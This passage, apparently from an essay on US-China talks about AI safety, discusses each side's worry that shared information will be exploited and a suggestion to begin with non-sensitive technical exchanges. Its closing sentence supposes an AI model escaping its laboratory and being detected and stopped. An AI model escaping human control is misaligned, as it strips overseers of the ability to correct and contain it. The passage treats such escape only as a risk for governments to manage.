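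Each side also has reason to worry about how the other will use what it learns. Former American officials argued in July that talks on AI safety would give Washington valuable insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities (Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). That argument helps justify the talks to sceptics in Washington, but it also gives Chinese officials a reason to say less. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution has suggested starting with technical information that reveals nothing sensitive. For an escaped model, that could mean telling the other side how to detect and stop it without describing how the laboratory built it.
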